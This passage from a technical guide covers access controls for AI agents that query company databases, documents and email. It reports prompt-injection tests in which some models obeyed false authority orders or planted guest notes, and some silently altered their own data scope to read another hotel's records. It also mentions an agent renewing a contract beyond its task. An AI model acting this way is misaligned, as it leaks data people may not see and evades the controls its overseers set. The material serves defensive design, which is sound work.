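- **Additional rules.** PostgreSQL combines rules with OR by default, so a second rule can expose more rows. A rule meant to narrow access has to be marked as restrictive.
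- **Changes to data.** SQL Server uses separate rules to block forbidden writes. Microsoft's Fabric and Synapse analytics services support only the rules for filtering.
- **Copies of the table.** In SQL Server, a table's history needs its own rule, and a feature that records changes can expose whole rows that the main rule hides.

#### Restricted views

A view is a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. The company lets the agent's login read a filtered view and gives it no access to the table underneath.

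Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes database views designed for SQL, the standard database language, when it comes from an untrusted source such as a model. In its example, an airline customer asks "Where is my bag?" The model writes a query, but the application supplies the customer number separately, and the view returns only that customer's bags. One database login can serve every customer. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* lists two risks that these views address: attackers who manipulate the model, and models that write overly broad queries for honest users. Similarly, Oracle's database can add row conditions to SQL that a language model has generated.

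#### A single query builder

A company that can't change its database can send every query through one module of its application. In Baig and colleagues' version, the module can't build a query without a verified scope, and it adds the hotel condition to each one. The database connection accepts only queries from this module, so a developer who sends raw SQL gets an error.

#### What happens when something goes around the filter

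All three methods stop a developer from accidentally leaving out the hotel condition. They differ when code opens its own database connection with the same login.

| | Row-level security | Restricted views | Query builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the filter | On the table | In the view | In the application |
| A tool's author forgets the filter | The database still applies it | The view still applies it | The query fails with an error |
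| Code skips the usual route | Only rows within that connection's scope, or none if it has no scope | The database refuses access to the table | The database returns every hotel's rows |
| Change to the database | A rule for each table | A view for each table and a restricted login | None |

A company should therefore use row-level security or restricted views wherever it can, and treat a query builder as a stopgap. Baig and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their production system uses a query builder because changes to the main database need formal approval. They have tested the views only on a local copy.

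Row-level security and views also depend on the connection's stored scope. SQL Server can lock that value for the life of the connection, but MySQL can't. Software may also leave the lock off. Microsoft's documentation for Data API builder shows the tool sending the user's role with `@read_only = 0`, which lets the value be changed later. This is harmless if trusted software writes every statement on the connection, but it would be a serious weakness if the agent could send its own SQL.

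Applications often save time by reusing open connections from a pool, but a connection that still holds one manager's scope could then serve the next manager's request. To prevent this, the application has to reset the scope every time it takes a connection from the pool, or open a new connection for each request.

### Testing the tool with and without the argument

Baig and colleagues measured how much the argument matters. They gave agents a hotel task on behalf of a user who was entitled to three hotels but working in one. The agents had no database password, so the tool was meant to be their only route to the data. The researchers ran 373 trials with eight models from five providers, some through MCP and some through a command line, and compared three designs:

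- a tool with a hotel argument, where the server checked the user's entitlement;
- the same tool without the argument, where the server took the hotel from the session;
- a tool with the argument and the entitlement check, plus a standing instruction to the model never to retrieve another hotel's data.

In every trial except a few harmless control requests, the researchers tried to get a second hotel's data. They used an ordinary-sounding request for the second hotel's figures for a comparison, a message posing as an order from a higher authority, or an instruction planted in a guest's note. They counted leaks from the server's log, not from the agents' reports.

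#### Results with the argument present

The table shows how often each model obtained the second hotel's data when the tool had the argument and the model had no special instruction.

| Model | Ordinary-sounding request | False order from authority | Planted guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
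| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In the 41 trials with the ordinary-sounding request, agents tried to read the second hotel's data 26 times (63%), and the server allowed every attempt. The design guaranteed this, because the server checked only whether the user was entitled to the second hotel's data, and the user was. Only the 63% attempt rate depends on the models.

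Whether these 26 reads were leaks is debatable, because a manager might really want such a comparison. Baig and colleagues chose the request for that reason. Neither the server nor an attack detector can reliably distinguish it from a legitimate request, so the decision to include a second hotel has to be made elsewhere, such as in the menu in step 3.

The differences between models matter more than the averages. Claude refused every obvious attack but always fetched the comparison. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every false order but ignored every planted note. The GPT-5.6 versions refused everything, so behavior differed even between two generations from the same company. These models are older than the ones Zhao and Lin tested, and an organization that relies on a model's refusals would have to measure them again after every update.

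#### Results with the argument removed

Without the hotel argument, the tool never accepted a call for another hotel. Agents visibly tried to make such a call in 24 of the 56 trials with the ordinary-sounding request. The true number may be higher, because a valid call under MCP had no field for a hotel, so the log could not record an attempt.

Twelve of the 56 trials still leaked data, 11 with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4 mini. The test system kept the scope where some agents could alter it, and in these trials they did so without telling the user. In the researchers' production design, the scope is in a signed token, which the server rejects if anyone has changed it. Removing the argument therefore protects the data only if the agent cannot change the scope in any other way, including through tools unrelated to the database.

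Baig and colleagues first suspected that giving agents wide access to the test machine caused these leaks. They ran Claude 15 times with that access and 15 times without it, and nothing leaked either way. An agent needs such access to alter the scope, but a particular model won't necessarily do so when it has it. A company can control the access much more reliably than the model's behaviour.

#### Results with an instruction in the prompt

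The standing instruction also prevented leaks in all 33 trials with the ordinary-sounding request, though with that many trials the true leak rate could still be as high as about 10%. Fifteen of those trials used GPT-5.6 versions, which had refused the same request without the instruction. The other 18 are more informative because they used Claude, which had leaked in all 18 trials without the instruction. The researchers didn't test the instruction on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini, the two larger models that had obeyed attackers most often.

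*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompt instructions for models that write their own SQL. The researchers combined 53 databases with invented but plausible job roles to make 21,502 test cases. Each prompt contained a question and the role's permissions, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse. For example, a sales analyst who may read the sales table but not employees' departments asks which departments sell the most per employee.

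Telling models the permissions did not reliably prevent forbidden queries, and many models that score well on ordinary SQL tests did much worse when they had to follow permissions. Some reasoned correctly about the rules and then wrote a query that broke them. Fei and colleagues leave enforcement to the database and treat the model's compliance as a matter of usefulness, because a rejected query leaves the user without an answer. For that reason, it is sensible for a company to tell the model what the user may read.

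### What it costs in speed

A fixed scope can slow queries, especially when it covers several hotels. An index on the hotel column normally lets the database go straight to the relevant rows. Some ways of checking a row against a stored list of hotels prevent this, so the database scans the whole index instead.

Baig and colleagues tested this on a large production table with a scope of three hotels. The slowest check took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. Treating the list of hotels as a small table and joining it to the bookings returned the same rows in 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster. Writing the list directly into the query took 81 milliseconds, but application code would have to insert it each time. The join helped only on tables with an index on the hotel column, and about a fifth of the tables had no such index.

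The query builder became much slower than the restricted views as the number of hotels grew:

| Hotels in the scope | Query builder | Restricted views |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

The database stopped using the hotel index for the builder's queries somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels. The researchers blame the lack of an index covering both the hotel and whether a record has been deleted. They could not add one to test this because they had only a read-only copy. The missing index also explains most of the builder's added time at three hotels, where filtering out deleted records took 346 of the 387 extra milliseconds.

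Opening a new connection for each request added 638 milliseconds, partly because the test ran over a private network link. The researchers had previously called this delay negligible but now think a connection pool with a careful reset is worth reconsidering.

All these times come from one company's database, and the thresholds would differ in another. But they do show that the safer method isn't always slower. Before turning on a filter that runs with every query, a company should check that each protected table has an index starting with the tenant column.

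### Checking that errors return nothing

A filter should return no rows when its scope is missing or damaged. Treating an empty list of hotels as "no restriction" is dangerous. When the list is empty, Baig and colleagues' builder adds a condition that can never be true (`1 = 0`).

In the researchers' tests, queries with an empty or unreadable scope returned no rows. The live server rejected all seven bad credentials they sent, including expired tokens, unsigned tokens and a token with widened permissions. Four attempts to inject an extra condition into a query returned only the permitted hotel's rows. The researchers also tested one real user's scope on every table the tools could read, and no row came from outside that scope.

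An automatic comparison between the live database and the list the builder relies on was just as useful. The list records which column identifies the hotel in each table and whether the table marks deleted records. Three entries were wrong, and one had caused the tools to return deleted records. The comparison now runs with every test.

Returning nothing can also lead to wrong answers. In one large table, more than three quarters of the rows had no hotel recorded, so the filter hid them from everyone. An agent counting rows in such a table will give a confident answer that is far too low. The company should fill in the missing values before connecting the agent.

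Three of the four researchers work for Fandaqah, which runs the system they measured, and outsiders can't inspect the production data. They also didn't test whether the live server accepts a valid token. Still, they report many results that count against their design, including the 12 leaks and the slow queries.

### Hidden rows that still leave traces

A filter can work perfectly and still reveal something about the rows it hides. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, USENIX Security 2026) shows this for databases and search engines that use post-filtering. Espiritu and Cash used ordinary accounts on their own test systems, and no forbidden record ever appeared in their results. They still recovered complete hidden rows from PostgreSQL tables with row-level security, and long passages of hidden emails from the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch.

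Earlier research could only confirm whether a guessed value was in the hidden data. Database suppliers had acknowledged that weaker risk for years. Microsoft's *Limiting access to data using row-level security* (2016) states that the feature is meant for application-controlled queries, and that people who can write their own may be able to infer that hidden rows exist. Microsoft's *Implement Row Level security* advises limiting user-written queries. Google Cloud's *Best practices for row-level security in BigQuery* says BigQuery hides some statistics about queries on protected tables for a similar reason.

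The finding matters for agents because the attacks work best when the attacker can send any query. If an agent has a tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, anyone who controls the model's output can send any query. A tool like `get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)` gives an attacker much less control over the query. Espiritu and Cash haven't tested their attacks against fixed queries, so these may still be vulnerable. Their tests also had conditions that favoured the attacker, such as data that fitted in memory or didn't change during the attack. Limiting the number of queries would slow the theft of a whole table, but stealing a single targeted record takes relatively few queries.

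When the rule simply matches each row's tenant to the user's, a company can defend against the attack on PostgreSQL by building indexes that start with the tenant column and writing the rule so that the database can use them. With both changes, the attack did no better than guessing, but with only one it remained fully effective. More complicated rules may not fit this pattern, and a table with many searchable columns would need many such indexes. For the search engines, the researchers suggest excluding documents the user can't see from the calculation of relevance scores.

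On 25 January 2026, PostgreSQL, Elastic and OpenSearch received a report of the attacks, and all three had acknowledged it by 9 February. Elastic considered the problem a low priority, so a company can't assume that an update will solve it.

### When to use fixed queries or separate storage

Fixed query templates suit questions that a company can predict. A developer writes and reviews each query in advance, the model chooses one and fills in details such as dates, and the server supplies the scope. Google Cloud includes such templates in QueryData, its service for answering questions from databases. Unanticipated questions go unanswered until someone adds a template. Letting the agent write its own SQL in those cases removes the restriction, because an attacker can ask for something that no template covers.

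Free-form SQL over restricted views is reasonable when a user who learned something about the hidden rows would do little harm, for example when analysts explore their own department's sales figures.

Espiritu and Cash point out that giving each tenant its own database or search index closes the indirect channel entirely. The extra upkeep is justified when tenants are outside customers who can send free-form queries, or when the existence of a record is itself sensitive, as with a patient at a clinic or an employee under investigation. Separate databases or indexes are also safer when the access rule is too complicated for the tenant-first indexes.

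The hotel company could keep its own hotels in one database and rely on row-level security to separate them. If it also sold the service to rival chains, each chain should have its own database, with row-level security separating the hotels inside it. Each database needs its own login, and ordinary software should choose which login to use, as with the departmental accounts.

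## Choosing a pattern for each kind of data and each action

The complaints assistant might search letters, look up revenue, read the travel policy and reply to a customer. These actions involve different data and risks, so a company should choose controls for each one instead of for the agent as a whole. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* also says many agents will need several kinds of access. In its example, a customer service agent uses the user's authority to fetch a customer's data and its own identity to read the company's knowledge base.

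### The procedure

1. **List every data source and every action.** Give each its own line, even if one system provides several of them. *The Data Agent Stack* treats querying, exporting, publishing a report and changing data as separate capabilities, because permission for one doesn't imply permission for another. Search indexes and other copies belong on the list too.
2. **Do permissions differ by user?** If everyone who will see the results may read the whole source, the agent can use its own identity. If not, some component has to apply the user's permissions.
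3. **Is a user present?** A signed-in user's identity can travel with the request. A job that runs without a user needs its own identity, a fixed set of data and known recipients.
4. **Can the source identify that user?** If so, an on-behalf-of exchange lets it apply the permissions it already holds. If not, a service in front of the source has to look up the user's permissions and restrict each query.
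5. **Is the data copied into an index?** The index needs its own permission filter, even if the original system enforces permissions correctly.
6. **Does the action change or send anything?** If it does, the agent should only propose it, and another component should carry it out.
7. **What would the reach be?** Work out what the agent could read or change under the chosen controls if an attacker wrote all its requests. If that is more than the company can accept, narrow one of the controls and work it out again.

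Step 2 needs the most care, because after a wrong "no", the user's permissions no longer apply to anything that follows. A revenue table may look like general business data to the developer connecting it, even though the account manager has no right to see it. The person responsible for the data should answer the question in step 2.

A wrong "yes" does less harm. Salesforce argues that sending a user's token to a service that doesn't need it gives attackers more places to steal it and makes a simple lookup depend on the login system.

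Under step 2, an assistant's own identity is enough for exchange rates but not for salaries. This distinction reconciles two pieces of Google's advice that can look contradictory. Google Cloud recommends the agent's own identity when an agent it hosts calls its other cloud services. But Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* describes a service identity as potentially problematic for assistants that work closely with a user, because they act for that user.

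On step 3, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* agrees with Microsoft that agents working alone should use only their own identity.

A company may not learn the answer to step 4 until the middle of a project. Mission Cloud, a consultancy, planned for an agent to call the analytics platform Qlik under a machine identity, then found that this wouldn't preserve each user's permissions. A company can check early by sending the same request for two users with different permissions and comparing the results.

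Step 7 is based on the worst case because an agent chooses its calls at runtime. AWS points out that a developer can read the code to learn which tools an agent has, but not which ones it will use. Even without an attacker, an agent asked to clear out temporary files might mistake production data for them and delete it.

### Decisions for eight common cases

| Data or action | Recommended pattern | Reason | Fallback |
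|---|---|---|---|
| Personal mail and files | Pass-through, limited to the folders the task needs | The data belongs to one person, and a mailbox is full of text from strangers | The user attaches the relevant messages |
| Shared documents | Pass-through to the store, a permission filter in any index, and a limited collection for the agent | Each document can have different readers | A separate index for each group, or only documents that everyone may read |
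| Warehouse tables | The user's identity with row-level security or restricted views, and read-only access to named tables | Permissions often differ by row, and a model can write a query for anything its login can read | Fixed queries whose scope comes from the user's session |
| Public or reference data | The agent's own read-only identity | Every user gets the same answer, so a user's token adds risk and no protection | A separate copy that contains nothing restricted |
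| Regulated records | All three controls, for one person or case at a time | One disclosure can do lasting harm | No agent access; the assistant links to the system that holds the record |
| Outside vendor accounts | The user's consent at the vendor, with the token stored outside the agent | The vendor decides what each of its users may do | A vendor account that can read only what all the agent's users may see |
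| Scheduled jobs | The agent's own identity, fixed queries and fixed recipients | Nobody is signed in | One person's refresh token, for a job that serves only that person |
| Writes and messages | The agent proposes, and another component checks the proposal, gets approval and carries it out | A mistake may be impossible to reverse | A draft that the user sends or enters |

An agent's own identity tends to gain permissions over time, which matters most for reference data and scheduled jobs. Google Cloud's principal access boundaries limit the resources an agent can reach, even if an administrator later grants it more permissions.

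For vendor accounts, AWS's service stores each token under both the agent and the user it belongs to, so an agent working for one employee can't retrieve another employee's token.

#### Regulated records

Personnel, medical and financial records often have strict rules about who may see them. In an AWS example, a personnel application lets employees see only their own pay and benefits. After an administrator registers the application once, an employee can ask the agent for her benefits, and an on-behalf-of exchange ensures that the application returns only her data.

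Pass-through works well there because Sarah is allowed to read only one person's records. A payroll administrator may be allowed to read everyone's, and then the company also needs a retrieval boundary, such as a token limited to the records of one employee picked from a menu.

Access controls may not satisfy every legal duty that applies to these records, so a company needs legal advice before it connects them. It also makes sense to connect them last. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised starting with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, according to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026).

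#### Fallbacks that change the answer

A fallback can comply with every permission and still mislead the user. Suppose the account manager asks whether complaints are rising. She can't read the complaints table, so the assistant uses a weekly summary that leaves out complaints settled by telephone. The summary might show complaints falling when the full table shows them rising.

*The Data Agent Stack* recommends comparing the two sources before substituting one for the other. The comparison should include how current they are, which records they cover and how they define each measure. The assistant should then tell the user which source it used and what that source leaves out, without revealing the restricted source's contents or title. A company can make these comparisons in advance and list the approved substitutes, so the model doesn't have to judge whether two tables are equivalent.

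### A worked example of reach

Suppose a company stores 1,000,000 documents. A clerk may read 50,000 of them, and a director may read 600,000. The agent's own identity gives it access to a collection of 40,000, of which the clerk may read 5,000 and the director may read 30,000.

| Control | Reach for the clerk | Documents the clerk may not read | Reach for the director | Documents the director may not read |
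|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through alone | 50,000 | 0 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Service identity alone | 40,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Both together | 5,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |

Pass-through alone keeps users from seeing documents they aren't allowed to see. But if the director's agent reads an instruction planted by an attacker, the attacker can use the agent to reach 600,000 documents, 15 times as many as the agent's job requires.

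A service identity alone is worse for confidentiality than pass-through, even though it lets the clerk reach fewer documents (40,000 instead of 50,000). The clerk has no right to see 35,000 of those 40,000 documents, or 87.5%. A company therefore has to check both how many documents a user can reach and how many of those the user has no permission to see.

Applying both controls cuts the clerk's reach by 90% compared with pass-through, and the director's by 95%. But the clerk can't use the agent to find the other 45,000 documents they are allowed to open. If staff often need some of them, the company should add those documents to the agent's collection instead of removing the limit.

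To find the overlap, the company has to check each document in the agent's collection against each user's permissions, because the size of each list isn't enough to calculate it. A clerk who can read 50,000 documents and an agent that can read 40,000 might have anywhere from none to 40,000 in common. If the agent's collection were a random sample of the store, the clerk could read 5% of it on average, or 2,000 documents, and the director 60%, or 24,000. The overlaps in the example are larger, which would be expected if a team had filled the collection with documents its staff use.

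A retrieval boundary reduces the reach further. If the clerk is working on one customer and may read 120 of the collection's 200 documents about that customer, the reach is 120.

These figures are for one user's requests. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document that both the clerk's agent and the director's agent read, the attacker can reach everything that either agent can. That is between 30,000 and 35,000 documents, depending on how many the clerk and the director have in common. An instruction in a document that the whole company reads could expose most of the agent's collection even with both controls in place, so the size of the collection matters however carefully the company checks each user's permissions.

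A count also gives every document equal weight, although one acquisition plan may matter more than 10,000 old newsletters. It therefore makes sense to count the most sensitive documents separately.

### Separating a proposal from its execution

Counting is even less useful for actions, since one payment can do more damage than thousands of reads. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests measuring the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome that an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For an email tool, this might be a message that delivers customer records to an attacker if the agent can send emails by itself, but an unsent draft if it can only propose them.

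Permission checks alone can't provide that independent decision. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which is outside the agent's task.

Slides from UT Austin describe a way to separate the two stages:

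1. The agent prepares an exact action, including its target, values and recipients, using a snapshot of the current data.
2. Ordinary software checks that the action is valid.
3. A person approves a digest of the action. A digest, also called a hash, is a short code calculated from the details, and it changes if any of them changes.
4. The software confirms that the action and the underlying data haven't changed since approval.
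5. The software carries out the action and keeps a receipt.

The slides contrast this with giving an agent production credentials and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent would then decide whose grades to change and whom to notify while already making the changes.

The separation works only if the agent has no credential that can carry out the action. Otherwise, a planted instruction could make the agent skip the proposal and act directly.

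Asking for approval every time would tire people out, and they might stop reading what they approve. UT Austin's slides therefore base the control on how serious an action is and how easily someone can reverse it. Reading logs or editing a private working copy can be automatic. A draft in a shared system requires a notification, and a person must approve the exact action for an email, a grade or a software release. Microsoft similarly lets agents create drafts freely but requires policy checks, and often the user's approval, before they send, delete or update anything. It also suggests limiting the permission itself, so that a tool that updates customer records, for example, can change only certain fields for certain customers.

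Some suppliers give the agent more freedom. Auth0, which sells login software, describes an agent that checks an employee's submission for missing required details, such as the amount or the merchant, and emails the employee from the manager's Gmail account if it finds any. It uses a short-lived token that the manager has authorised once. The token's short lifetime doesn't stop the agent itself from sending a harmful message. Automatic sending is reasonable if ordinary software takes the address from the company directory and fills in a fixed template. If the model can choose the recipient and write the text, an attacker could use the manager's account to send almost anything.

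OpenAI warns that an approval check on sending can't undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another route. The approver also needs to see the action's full effect and destination, because they couldn't catch a wrong address on a page that showed only "Allow email?"

### Sakura Sky's agent with four servers

The consultancy Sakura Sky has published a design that applies many of these choices to one agent. Stevens (2026), in *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It*, bases the agent on arrangements that the firm often sees among its clients. Employees use it to sort support tickets, answer questions about company data and reply to customers. It reaches its data and tools through four MCP servers, and Stevens (2026), in *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, chooses an identity for each:

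| Server | Whose authority it receives | Stevens's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The employee's, through an on-behalf-of token | The results should match what the employee could read directly |
| BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | The agent's | The tasks use a fixed set of tables, and applying each employee's row permissions would take extra engineering |
| Outside ticketing system | The employee's, with the vendor's token in a Google credential store | Only the employee can grant access to that account |
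| Company email | That of the employee who approves the message | The agent never holds an email token, and the mail server knows who approved |

#### Why the email tool only proposes a message

Anyone who can write to the support address can add text to the input of this agent's model. The agent can also query customer data and send messages outside the company, so a single ticket could influence what it looks up and where it sends the answer. Stevens observes that companies usually review such tools one at a time, and often nobody is responsible for how they connect.

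If the agent held an email token, it could complete that chain before anyone noticed. Instead, it can only propose a message. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, describes how the company's backend, the server between the employee's browser and the agent, releases it:

1. A policy check outside the model examines each tool call and allows it, refuses it or holds it for approval. The check takes into account whether the session has read untrusted text or sensitive data, and it treats every session as having read untrusted text from the start.
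2. The employee signs in again shortly before approving the message.
3. A single hash ties the approval to that employee, the task, the ticket and the exact contents of the call, including the recipients.
4. The backend checks all of these, obtains an email token from the approver's sign-in and sends the message.

If a planted instruction makes the agent change the address after approval, the hash no longer matches and the backend refuses to send the message. The employee could still approve a message that was already wrong. After trying the design on tickets, Stevens settled on a stricter rule for customer data. Replies without customer data can go out after approval, but those with account data remain drafts that an employee has to send.

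#### What the design leaves exposed

The backend is the most valuable target for an attacker. *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) explains that the agent never sees the employee's sign-in token, so it relies on the backend to identify the employee. Only the cloud platform's permissions prevent other software from calling the agent and naming a different employee, and Stevens found that many more roles could reach the agent than he expected. An attacker who controls the backend can also access the company's own servers as any recently active employee.

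The warehouse is less well protected in ordinary use. BigQuery applies the agent's permissions to every question, so all employees who can ask data questions can reach the same data. Stevens argues that the tasks use a fixed set of tables. That limits what the agent can read, but it doesn't establish that every employee is allowed to read those tables. Colleagues who receive an answer by email also need permission to see them.

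Stevens also warns that customers' own words can reach the model through the warehouse, for example from a free-text column in an orders table.

The policy check restrains a model that an attacker has misled, but not malicious code running inside the agent's process. Stevens assumes that such code could use any credential the agent holds, including an employee's document token. This affects the warehouse too, because as of October 2026, Google's BigQuery server offered a tool called `execute_sql`, which can change data, alongside the read-only version the agent is supposed to use. Stevens therefore blocks `execute_sql` through the cloud platform's permissions instead of relying on the policy check.

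### Salesforce's Finport example

Finport is a fictional investment app that Salesforce uses to demonstrate its MuleSoft gateway. A broker agent receives each customer's request and passes it to more specialised agents. Three requests show three ways of handling identity:

- **Showing the customer's portfolio.** The gateway exchanges the customer's token for a new one at each step, first for the portfolio agent and then for its MCP server. The server therefore knows whose holdings to return.
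- **Describing market trends.** This information is the same for everyone, so the gateway attaches the broker's own credential and sends no customer identity.
- **Transferring $5,000 to an outside savings account.** The bank has its own login system and can't use Finport's token. The gateway asks the app to show the bank's login page, the customer signs in, and the gateway attaches the bank's token to the transfer request.

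An administrator sets the login method for each connection in the gateway, and the agents contain no login code. A misled model therefore can't change whose permissions a call uses, though it can still call the wrong agent.

This protection depends on the gateway. Anyone who can edit its settings can change the identity attached to each call, and an agent with another network route to the portfolio server could bypass the gateway. The bank's token also travels inside a message until the gateway removes it, so a company that copies this design should check that no log or agent stores the message before then.

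The bank transfer has a more serious gap. Signing in proves who the customer is and gives the agent access to the bank, but it doesn't restrict the transfer to the amount and account the customer chose. In Salesforce's description, the transaction server makes the transfer once it receives the request with the bank's token, and no step compares the final transfer with what the customer asked for. An agent that had read a planted instruction could change the amount to $50,000 or send the money to another account, unless the bank asked for its own confirmation. The customer should approve the exact amount and account, and the transaction server should refuse any transfer that doesn't match.

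### Where the designs agree

Sakura Sky and Salesforce both choose an identity for each connection. They use the user's authority for the user's own records, ask the user to sign in at outside vendors, and don't let the model choose the identity. Their agreement is useful, but it isn't independent proof that the approach works, because Sakura Sky sells cloud and security services and Salesforce sells the gateway that Finport depends on. Finport is also fictional, so it has no record of resisting attacks.

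Finport and Sakura Sky use a service identity for different reasons. Finport uses one for public market data, which satisfies step 2 of the procedure. Sakura Sky uses one for company tables, partly because applying each employee's permissions would be more work. A company that copies Sakura Sky's choice has to check that every recipient is allowed to see the data.

AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes similar choices for an assistant shared by sales and finance staff. For customer records in a database, the agent exchanges the user's signed token for temporary credentials that work only for that user's department. The agent's own role can't read those records. For data held in Salesforce, the agent uses an on-behalf-of token, and Salesforce controls which records the user may see.

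The document search in AWS's design is less strict. The agent's own role can search the whole collection, and the agent's code adds a filter for the user's department. The code takes the department from the signed token, so a planted instruction that affects only the model can't change it. But an attacker who took over the code could leave out the filter and read both departments' documents. AWS acknowledges that the application enforces this filter and suggests a separate collection for each department where a company needs stronger isolation. Each collection then needs its own credentials, as separate databases do.

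## Controlling data after the agent has read it

Pass-through, scoped identities and retrieval boundaries limit what an agent may read, but not who else may receive it. The account manager may open every complaint about customer 4471 but may not publish them, and the same limit should apply to her assistant. Zhou and Zhang note that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Even when all three controls work correctly on every read, an agent can disclose data to someone who has no right to it by posting an answer in a chat, saving it where others can find it, passing it to another agent or sending an email.

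### Answers that several people can read

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The officer is allowed to read salary data, so the agent can too, and it might include salaries in an answer that the whole channel sees. OAuth was designed for software that acts for one person and, according to the white paper, has no standard way to apply only the permissions that all the channel's members share.

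Suppose the account manager asks the assistant, in a channel of five people, why customer 4471 is unhappy. She may read 120 documents about the customer. The other members may read some of them:

| Member | Documents this person may read, out of the 120 | Documents that everyone so far may read |
|---|---|---|
| Account manager | 120 | 120 |
| Head of support | 120 | 120 |
| Support agent | 80 | 80 |
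| Company lawyer | 60 | 45 |
| Outside contractor | 15 | 12 |

The answer may draw on only 12 documents, a tenth of what the account manager could use in private. Each of the other 108 would reach at least one person who isn't allowed to open it. The rule is the same as for combining controls, but applied to people:

**shareable data = permissions of member 1 ∩ permissions of member 2 ∩ … ∩ permissions of member 5**

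One member can greatly change how many documents the assistant can use. Without the contractor, it could use 45. A member's seniority shouldn't affect this number. In the formal model of *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a senior user's request can take precedence over a junior's, but the agent may still reveal a user's information only to people the policy authorises.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) proposes that the company calculate this overlap before the search and give the agent a token limited to it, so that the restricted documents never reach the model. Kolhe leads Okta's product strategy for AI agents and reports no measurements. The post cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 as support, but all four involved attackers, and in one the attacker impersonated a legitimate user, which checking the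 channel's members wouldn't have stopped. The argument for the overlap rests on the salary example, which involves no attacker.

Two existing products use simpler rules. In a Teams group chat, Microsoft 365 Copilot posts its answer to everyone if all members have access to the sources it used. Otherwise, it shows the answer only to the person who asked, who can then choose whether to share it. The asker gets a full answer, but can also release content that the others have no permission to open. The asker may not know which sentences came from a restricted file.

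Glean, a workplace search company, limits public replies to broadly shared content, such as documents that anyone in the organisation can find. A user can then request a private answer that includes restricted sources. The software doesn't need to check who is in the channel, but the rule excludes restricted documents even when every member can read them. A customer on the Glean Community forum asked for a finer rule, pointing out that colleagues can't correct a wrong answer that only one person sees. Administrators can also let agents use the requesting user's permissions, which would recreate the salary problem in a public reply.

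A refusal can leak information too. If the assistant writes "I can't answer because the contractor isn't cleared for the legal file", it discloses that a legal file exists. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, makes authorisation decisions outside the model and instructs the model not to mention who has access when it refuses. The assistant could instead offer the account manager a private answer.

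The overlap in channel members' permissions can change after the assistant posts its answer. If someone joins later and can scroll back through the channel, that person's permissions matter too. A company should either hide earlier messages from new members or, in channels that people often join, limit the assistant to broadly shared content.

### Data that outlives a withdrawn permission

Suppose the account manager moves to another region on Monday and loses access to customer 4471's complaints. On Tuesday the database rejects her request and the search filter excludes the letters. But last week's conversation contains a summary of the letters, and the assistant can answer from that without querying either system.

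The harm may extend beyond the summary she has already read, because the conversation history can also contain passages that the assistant retrieved but never displayed. A planted instruction could extract those later. According to Zhou and Zhang, withdrawing access can block future reads, but information already in the workflow needs its own controls, and nobody can take back information that a recipient already has.

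In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether agent memory systems respect the withdrawal of a policy. They loaded five systems with an old company policy, such as a rule that one reviewer may approve a software release, and the policy that replaced it. They then asked each system an ordinary question and gave the results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. They used nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each scenario-model pair.

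None of the systems enforced the withdrawal of the old policy in every case. Some never recorded it, one recorded it but didn't show it to the application, and others showed it but still returned the old policy in at least one configuration. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Checking who wrote each policy wouldn't have helped, because the company wrote both.

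Shen and colleagues propose a guard that checks every record when the agent reads it. The guard withholds a record if the system has visibly marked it as revoked or if it contradicts its replacement. Their experiment concerned outdated policies, not lost file permissions, and the difference matters for the remedy. The complaints are still accurate after the account manager moves, so nothing contradicts them. The guard would need a link to the permissions on the original documents:

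1. The application saves the identifiers of the source documents with every summary, memory and cached answer.
2. Before the agent reuses a saved item, ordinary software checks whether the current user may still read every source.
3. If any check fails, the software withholds the item, and the agent has to search again with the user's current permissions.
4. The application deletes items whose sources it can't identify after a short period.

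Anything made from an item has to carry that item's source list. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) infers that a company must check copies, summaries and derived rules separately, because removing the source may not remove its influence. If the assistant has turned the complaint letters into a standing note such as "offer customer 4471 a discount", the note needs the same identifiers as the letters.

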